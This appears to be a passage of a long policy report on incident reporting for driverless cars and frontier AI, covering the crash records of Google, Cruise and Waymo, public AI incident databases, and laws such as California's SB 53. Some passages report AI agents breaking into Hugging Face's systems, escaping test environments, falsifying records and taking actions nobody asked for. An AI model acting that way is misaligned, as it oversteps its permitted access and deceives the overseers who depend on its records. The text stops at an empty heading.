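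Wong wanted reports from the governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI, because most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. The reports would include failures that do no harm and fall below existing reporting thresholds. Users' reports would be easier to keep anonymous, since far more organisations use frontier models than build them. But users can't see training or internal testing, where OpenAI's agents and Claude did much of what the companies disclosed in 2026. The pilot would also miss people harmed by a model they don't use, such as the moderator of the German wiki, unless it accepted their reports.

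EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary exchange that would respect security and commercial secrets. Wong's plan borrows aviation's interest in near misses, but published accounts describe no equivalent of the FAA's waiver. A company that reports its own misuse of a model would have to trust each participating government not to use the report against it. Countries would probably need to agree on protections like the waiver before they could expect candid reports.

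After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced expert talks among interested countries. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland joined a separate pledge to share warnings about serious incidents, along with other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies, including ones that build the models.

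## What happened after driverless-car companies reported their first crashes?

Driverless-car companies have publicly reported their crashes since 2015, probably longer than any other companies have reported failures of AI systems. Voluntary and compulsory reports began within a year of each other, but only the compulsory ones continued.

### Google's version

In September 2014, California began requiring companies testing driverless cars on its roads to report accidents to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The public learned little from these reports until May 2015, when the Associated Press examined the state's records. Google then acknowledged 11 accidents in six years of testing, and the parts maker Delphi acknowledged one. Both companies blamed humans and said no one was injured, according to Levin (2015).

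A month later Google began publishing monthly reports. Digital Trends' *Google now reporting every self-driving car accident* (2015) traces this decision to the Associated Press story. The first report summarised 12 accidents. "Not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident," Google wrote, as quoted by Geier (2015). In one case, an employee who was driving the car on an errand ran into a stopped vehicle.

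Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had been pressing Google for months, wanted the official accident reports rather than Google's own account. Its privacy director complained that "it's Google's version and they want us to take their word for it" (Fleet News Daily's *Google Reluctantly Reveals Driverless Car Crash Stats*). The official reports were still confidential under California law that June (Robohub's *Google to release monthly driving reports*, 2015). By October the public could read them, but the companies had written those too, and Consumer Watchdog objected that the DMV relied completely on their accounts (Fortune, 2015).

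Google's monthly reports ended in late 2016, around the time its project became a separate company, Waymo, but California's collision reports continued. A company testing driverless cars in the state must report any collision that causes injury, death or property damage within ten days, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) posts each report individually. It had received 915 by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

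### Why disengagements misled

California also made companies report every year how often their test cars disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a case where automated driving ends because the technology has failed or because safety requires a human to take over. Whether the technology failed is fairly objective, but whether safety required a takeover depends on the company's judgment.

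Google's first report shows how much that judgement mattered. Its test drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times. Google replayed each case in a simulator and concluded that, without the driver, the car would have touched something in 13 of them and its software would have been at fault in ten of those (Fortune, 2016). A reader could therefore count 69, 13 or ten serious failures, and only Google could check the two lower figures.

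Google presented the trend as good news. Only five of the 13 cases came from the 370,000 miles its cars drove in 2015, or one per 74,000 miles. Takeovers as a whole had also become much rarer. The cars had probably improved, but the figure could fall for other reasons:

- A cautious driver who takes over early adds a disengagement, while a bolder one may add nothing, or a crash.
- Quiet suburban roads produce fewer takeovers than city centres, so a company can improve its rate by changing its routes.
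- Companies described causes in their own terms. Waymo often cited "perception discrepancies", which meant that a camera or other sensor system had failed to detect an object correctly. It explained this only after the DMV asked, according to Consumer Watchdog. The DMV put questions about these reports to eight companies, Edelstein, in *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings*, reports.
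- The duty covered only testing. Test cars drove about 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which also had a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, and the trips under that permit did not count.

A company that told its drivers to intervene less would therefore have looked safer while taking more risk. The reports continued for a decade anyway, perhaps because little other data was available. In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins called them a reminder of how few measures of success the industry had.

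California stopped requiring companies to report disengagements in rules adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report how far their cars drive, when a car stops in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it, and when a test driver takes over after a system failure. They must also report hard braking by test cars on faster roads, defined as deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second. A sensor can measure this without anyone judging what safety required. AI developers could learn from this change, because a count of times a model "misbehaved" depends on someone's judgment, just as a count of disengagements does.

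### The federal order

Until 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order to 108 companies, requiring them to report the most serious crashes within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, 2021). The order covers both cars that drive themselves and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human stays responsible. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

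NHTSA has amended the order three times. The current thresholds and deadlines come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

| Result of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Five days | No report |
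| Only lesser property damage | By the 15th of the next month, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. If it still lacks some information after five days, it has to say so and send an update later. Late or untruthful reports can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day. Under its September 2026 framework, OpenAI has much more control over its own deadlines.

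The reports are public, but they are hard to compare. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. A reader trying to work out why a car crashed would most want these items. The order also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) states that the programme was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

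Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. A driverless car records its own crashes in detail, while the maker of an ordinary car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash until a customer complains. A company that monitors its cars more closely will therefore report more crashes. Some totals on NHTSA's data page exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies reported the same crash with different details.

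The 2025 amendment ended the 24-hour report, the duty to file when there was nothing to report, and most duplicate reports. It also dropped tow-aways as a reason to report crashes involving driver assistance. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised it for leaving out crashes that companies used to report and for doing little about underreporting. The order could easily have disappeared that year, since Reuters had reported that advisers to the incoming president wanted to scrap it, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* finds the order's basic structure unchanged.

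In 2026, NHTSA rejected proposals to add near misses and independent verification to its crash-reporting order. It argued that both would burden companies and that verification would delay reports. The order seems to work as an early warning without them. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes of driverless systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

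### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. It played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections probably kept people in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about it by the time Cruise met the mayor's office, according to The Verge. But Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian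 incident* (2024) reports that some of the staff who had to explain the crash learned of the dragging only while watching the video with officials.

Cruise also did not correct its press statement. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to a "myopic focus" on rebutting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the collision (IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Cruise was right that a human driver had started the collision. But like Google in its 2015 reports, Cruise concentrated on who was to blame, and it did so at the expense of addressing what its car did next.

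The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video, which Cruise denied. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

The federal penalties came later and were much smaller. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first reports under the Standing General Order had omitted the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and GM stopped funding the taxi service late that year.

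The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, after interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's whole report, including its reconstruction of what the staff knew and when. METR's review of OpenAI's agents did not attempt such a reconstruction. But Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, so the omission was temporary. By then the DMV probably no longer trusted Cruise.

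### Did the punishment change how others reported?

Nobody seems to have compared other companies' reports before and after the Cruise case. The number of crash reports can't show whether the case changed reporting, because Waymo was expanding quickly at the same time. Cruise lost far more by omitting the dragging than it would have by describing it on the first day. That gave companies a strong reason to make their required reports complete, but less reason to volunteer anything else.

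The handling of stalled cars suggests that companies volunteered little information. Driverless cars had been stopping in traffic since at least 2021, but companies did not have to tell the DMV. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV learned of these stops only from social media and the news. In December 2025, more than two years after the Cruise crash, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to stop 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Four months later, California required companies to report such stops.

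The episode changed the regulator more clearly. The DMV's only formal penalties had been to suspend or revoke a permit, and it had used them against just two companies. In August 2023, after a series of disruptive incidents, it had persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the 2026 rules gave it formal power to restrict a company's fleet size, locations or hours. Milder penalties may also encourage reporting, because a company that admits a moderate failure no longer has to fear losing its whole business.

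### Waymo's good figures and its freeway ban

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By late 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries over the miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel. These figures are more useful than raw crash counts because they account for distance, but they depend on mileage data that the federal order doesn't collect, so outsiders need Waymo's cooperation to check them nationally.

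A driverless-car company can have a good average safety record while its cars repeatedly fail in one situation. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the following sequence of events. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled its software because cars were driving into construction zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents on closed stretches of freeway. Waymo later resumed freeway rides, and on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

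On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Campbell, 2026, in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). The public learned of the order six days later. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collision, so the federal order would not have required a report of it. The same is probably true of the encounter with the highway patrol. The most serious restriction on the industry's largest operator came from events that a crash-reporting system does not cover. California police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but they leave the notice in the car and don't have to send a copy to the DMV. The company has to forward it to the DMV within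 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

### What lasted

| Early choice | Who made it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly public summary | Google, 2015 | Ended in 2016 |
| The company writes the account of each crash | California, 2014 | Still the practice in California and nationally |
| Anyone can read individual reports | California, by October 2015 | Still the practice, though companies can ask NHTSA to withhold narratives |
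| Disengagements as a yearly measure | California | Replaced in April 2026 |
| A federal report within 24 hours | NHTSA, 2021 | Replaced by five days in 2025 |
| No duty to report near misses | California and NHTSA | Unchanged nationally; California now collects hard braking and stalled cars |

Regulators were the main reason companies reported crashes. Even Google's voluntary reports followed a news story that drew on compulsory filings, much as ChoicePoint's notice resulted from California's breach law. Companies had more influence over what the reports contained, because they wrote the narratives and, for years, decided what counted as a disengagement.

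A poor choice also lasted longer once it was in a regulation. Google could drop its monthly reports at any time, but the DMV took from August 2024 to April 2026 to get from a draft to final rules that no longer required disengagement reports. The federal crash form may last just as long, because California's new rules require companies to send the DMV their crash data in the federal format even if the federal government stops asking for it.

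## What can public databases record when companies do not report?

Regulators make driverless-car companies report their crashes, but no such rule covers most other AI failures. Anyone compiling a public record of those failures has to rely on whatever reaches the press, the courts or a company's website. The two best-known attempts are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and an OECD monitor. Both preserve a lot of evidence, but their totals are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

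### How a news story becomes an incident

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and the project encourages people to submit when in doubt. Editors then decide whether the report describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, quotes this definition. The record depends heavily on the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, who by July 2026 had contributed 902 new incidents, more than half of the total.

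Each incident gets a number, a title, a date and a short description, along with the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Editors attach later articles about the same event to the same number. Some entries also have a classification of the harm or the technical cause. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 188 of more than 750 incidents had a technical classification, which marks each cause as "known" or "potential".

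It isn't always clear what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A database editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. An editor could also count the events described in Anthropic's post of 30 July 2026 as one incident or three.

The OECD's monitor replaces the editors with software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

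1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which did actual harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
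4. Another model writes the title, summary and tags from three of the articles.
5. The system finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably show up as a separate event. The disclosures about the Hugging Face attack were spread over about six weeks, so the monitor may well have counted the attack several times.

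By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828. The OECD monitor had about 18,935 entries when the latest was dated 10 November and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of roughly 29 a day.

The OECD's total is more than ten times larger partly because it includes hazards, and the software applies that category broadly. The entries for 1 December in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a Danish central bank warning and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Another entry combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with a real attack on Canadian government networks, and is labelled an incident. The Canadian attack also has its own entry, so anyone adding up the entries would count it twice and treat the simulation as a harm.

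### What the entries leave out

*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared the information that three AI databases collected about each incident. The databases mostly recorded an incident's location and sector, with little about its causes, its effects or the response to it. The paper called for more information about training data, model updates and the system's inputs and outputs. Since no law required companies to provide this, the paper suggested accepting anonymous submissions, as aviation's confidential reporting system does.

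In December 2022, the AI Incident Database began letting developers and deployers add official responses to incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined how well this had worked, using all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports downloaded in March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 reports, across 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages. None of the 163 appeared to have been submitted directly by a company, and the five lacked the technical detail that would help others avoid the same failure.

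Richards and colleagues also conclude that accountability is no more likely when an incident can be traced to a company. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. But an unknown developer can't issue a statement, and the responses the editors tagged in those cases came from victims, parents and legislators. The figures therefore measure public reaction more than corporate accountability.

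Those reactions are still useful evidence. In 2023, fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school led to 21 tagged responses. The state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Families applied the pressure, and no AI developer had disclosed anything.

Some of the database's entries now draw on organisations' own notices. In mid-November 2026, four of the five latest incidents on its front page were based on a notice from an organisation involved or affected: Epoch AI, a research group whose website AI agents had tried to exploit; a Slovenian medical association; a Japanese city whose driverless bus had hit a wall; and a New York medical school. None of these notices came from a company that had built the AI. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which ones were involved.

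### Why a count can triple while nothing gets worse

Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents a year and 10% of them reach the press. A database that includes every press report records 10. The next year there are again 100 incidents, but journalists take more interest and 30% reach the press. The database now records 30, although AI is as safe as before.

More generally, the recorded count is the amount of use, multiplied by the number of incidents per unit of use, multiplied by the share that gets recorded. Very different changes can therefore produce the same total:

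| Year | Tasks (millions) | Incidents per million tasks | True incidents | Share recorded | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| More reporting | 10 | 10 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| More use | 30 | 10 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| More dangerous systems | 10 | 30 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Safer systems, more use and reporting | 20 | 5 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

In the last row, each task has become half as risky, but the count has tripled. Someone who sees only the final column can't tell these cases apart.

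Public-health agencies have the same problem when they count infections, because more testing finds more cases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed the agencies' methods in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They used driverless cars as a test case because California requires companies to report collisions, so they could compare the AI Incident Database with those reports. McGregor co-wrote the paper, so this was partly a test of his own database.

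The database matched California's collision reports poorly. From January 2019 to February 2025, it recorded at most four driverless-car incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in press coverage barely improved the match. The researchers then used each source to sort the months into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

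Some of the mismatch comes from scope. The database's series seems to include Tesla's driver-assistance crashes and some events outside California, which the state's reports on driverless testing don't cover. But even if the scopes matched, press coverage wouldn't give a reliable count, because journalists have little reason to write about minor crashes.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles that test cars had driven. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile fell, which they take as a sign that growing use explained the number of incidents. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This is a crude measure of how many people make fake videos.

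They propose that panels of experts combine the counts with what they know about each technology and declare which phase a risk is in, much as health agencies do in an epidemic. This would at least make the judgement explicit. At present, journalists often have to make it themselves. In January 2026, TIME reported that AI incidents had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, based on the database's count of media reports (Booth, 2026). A Guardian headline about deepfake fraud described one of the database's blog posts as a "study".

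### Reading the surge of 2026

The AI Incident Database grew faster as 2026 went on. It added 108 incidents in the three months to January (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), 109 in the three months to April and 148 in the three months to July. By mid-November it had added another 210, or about 60 a month, compared with 36 a month at the start of the year.

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic explain little of the rise up to July, because Atherton held several late-July cases involving AI agents for the next batch. He was also searching for older incidents that the English-language press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where he worked backwards through local coverage after noticing fake videos around an election. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

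The disclosures probably contributed more to the rise after July, but they also changed how hard people looked for incidents. The break-in that Anthropic disclosed in September had happened in January, and outside researchers such as Transluce were tracing agents' activity from the spring. A chart by publication date would show a sudden increase in incidents in autumn, though much of the change was in the share of incidents that people found and reported.

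AI agents may still have been more dangerous in 2026 than in 2025. They were more capable and people used them more, so the true number of incidents may well have risen too. Separating these causes would require figures on use, which press reports rarely contain. Anthropic's July account was unusually helpful because it gave the number of test runs searched. The OECD's finding that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news is less helpful, because that share also falls when coverage of other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices, increases.

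### Does fear of lawsuits keep companies away?

McGregor (2026) had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years most had not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he blames tort law, under which people sue for harm. The companies that understand AI failures best have a reason not to write them down, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to make them hand over any frank internal account of how an AI system hurt someone. He points to a March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result.

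He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He thinks governments should start with security incidents, because they already have ways of sharing those and the politics are easier.

Within six weeks of McGregor publishing his argument on 23 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so liability evidently doesn't always keep companies quiet. However, the victims already knew in both cases, so silence would have given either company little protection from a lawsuit. McGregor's explanation fits best when nobody outside the company knows about the failure, and the people who run a public database can't find those cases on their own.

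His advice to companies could make their products safer, but it would add little to the public record. If a company's lawyers turn each incident into a requirement, its engineers learn what to fix but its competitors don't. The anonymous submissions that Turri and Dzombak propose would reveal more, though readers could often guess which frontier developer was involved.

### Did the databases shape later forms?

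The clearest case is the OECD's standard form for AI incidents, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They gathered 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database, and kept 29. Ten were kept because they appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 because they added something important. The acknowledgements list McGregor and Kevin Paeth, another of the database's researchers, as contributors.

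McGregor writes that the OECD built on foundations the database helped lay, and that the framework prompted work on incident standards at the European standards body ETSI and the international body ISO. The first claim is fair, but the database was only one of four sources. The other three were the OECD's own, so a question could qualify for the list of ten without appearing in the database. The OECD also influenced the database's definitions. It separates actual harm from hazards, and Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's category for potential harms with the OECD's term.

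The form partly addresses Turri and Dzombak's complaint with optional questions about training data, the model, steps to reproduce the failure and action taken afterwards. Only seven answers are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A valid report can therefore leave out the date, the name of the system and the company that developed it. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more questions compulsory, and a regulator that wanted to trace failures back to developers would need to do so.

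The OECD's framework came out in March 2025, so the disclosures of summer 2026 did not influence it. The framework doesn't seem to have influenced them much either, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts look more like software post-mortems than answers to the OECD's questions. The OECD says its plan to let people submit incidents directly to the monitor is still under development.

So far the databases have done more to preserve evidence than to change what companies report. The AI Incident Database keeps the text of many reports as well as the links. Readers need a saved copy of the earlier version to spot changes when a company revises its account without saying so, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

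## Which features of the first disclosures have entered rules?

Unlike a database, which can only collect what is already public, a law can make a company report a failure that nobody else knows about. California and the EU both had such laws when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but neither law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. Officials have since cited the summer's incidents when calling for new rules, and three US agencies have published guidance that would cover most of those incidents. By early December 2026, no US law had lowered its reporting threshold in response.

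### The law in July 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York had passed its RAISE Act by July, but it takes effect at the start of 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets the deadlines that the Act leaves open.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
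|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or a catastrophe | Essentially California's | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including a developer's internal use | Largely California's | The most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The same models |
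| Clock | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | Two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; five for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same authorities |

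Under all four laws, reports go to officials, and none requires a company to publish an account of an incident. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will release only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. These laws would not have required the public accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that summer.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta write that it has a 72-hour deadline, like New York's, and essentially the same definition of an incident as California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists these three states as having enacted incident reporting for frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing California's SB 53, credits that law with inspiring the other two.

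California's breach-notice law spread to other states only after ChoicePoint's notice had shown the law's effect. SB 53's definition has spread even though, according to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours does not affect incidents that fall short of that definition.

People who work on these laws also move between institutions, which DiMaggio and Powell would recognise as a source of similar rules. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI.

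### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
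- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

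The attack fits much of this wording, except for the harm. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That describes the attack well, but the damage was far below the definition's billion-dollar threshold.

Only the deception clause requires no death, injury or damage, so the case for compulsory reporting depends on it. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to tempt models into deceiving their developer. METR also found that some agents had falsified records, which suggests deception. But those records looked like small experiments, and leaving a test environment is not the same as deceiving the developer. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that its agents' behaviour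 demonstrated a materially higher risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about that, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgement.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a law this narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. New York's legislature passed a similar definition in 2025, before the state switched to California's. Neither version required an injury, so the older wording would have come closer to covering the attack, but a developer would still have had to decide whether the incident made a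 critical harm more likely.

AEI defends the states' general approach, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. But SB 53 will gather little evidence about incidents because it excludes the best-documented AI incident so far. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

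The threshold is disputed in Europe too. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the attack, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. If the investigation establishes that such attacks are reportable, OpenAI's notice will have shaped European practice more than its public posts did. Other developers have also learned that reporting a doubtful case can lead to an investigation.

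### California's proposals

A month after admitting its agents' role, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This change of position is some of the better evidence that the incident affected the politics of reporting, although a company facing investigations also has a reason to appear cooperative.

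In September, Newsom issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. He also told state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

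The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- make companies develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency;
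- give the state power to cap the use of AI to design more capable successors without human input.

The announcement attributes the urgency partly to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. California thus acknowledges that the summer's events influenced it. But the announcement doesn't specify what the expanded reporting would cover or how quickly companies would have to report. Legislators still have to decide whether a case like Hugging Face's would count.

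### What the White House asked for

The federal government now often calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the term refers broadly to AI and is President Trump's preferred name for it. An "SI incident" in a federal document therefore doesn't imply that the system involved was smarter than people.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes four points focused on internal controls and independent audits. Duball expects the United States to stick with self-regulation.

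Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications and other unintended actions nine days later, and published its report the next day. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force considered this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

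The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar events. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. But no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

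In December, the six signatories agreed on dates for some of their commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary. None of the dates is a deadline for reporting an incident, and none applies to the auditors' findings.

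### The October guidance

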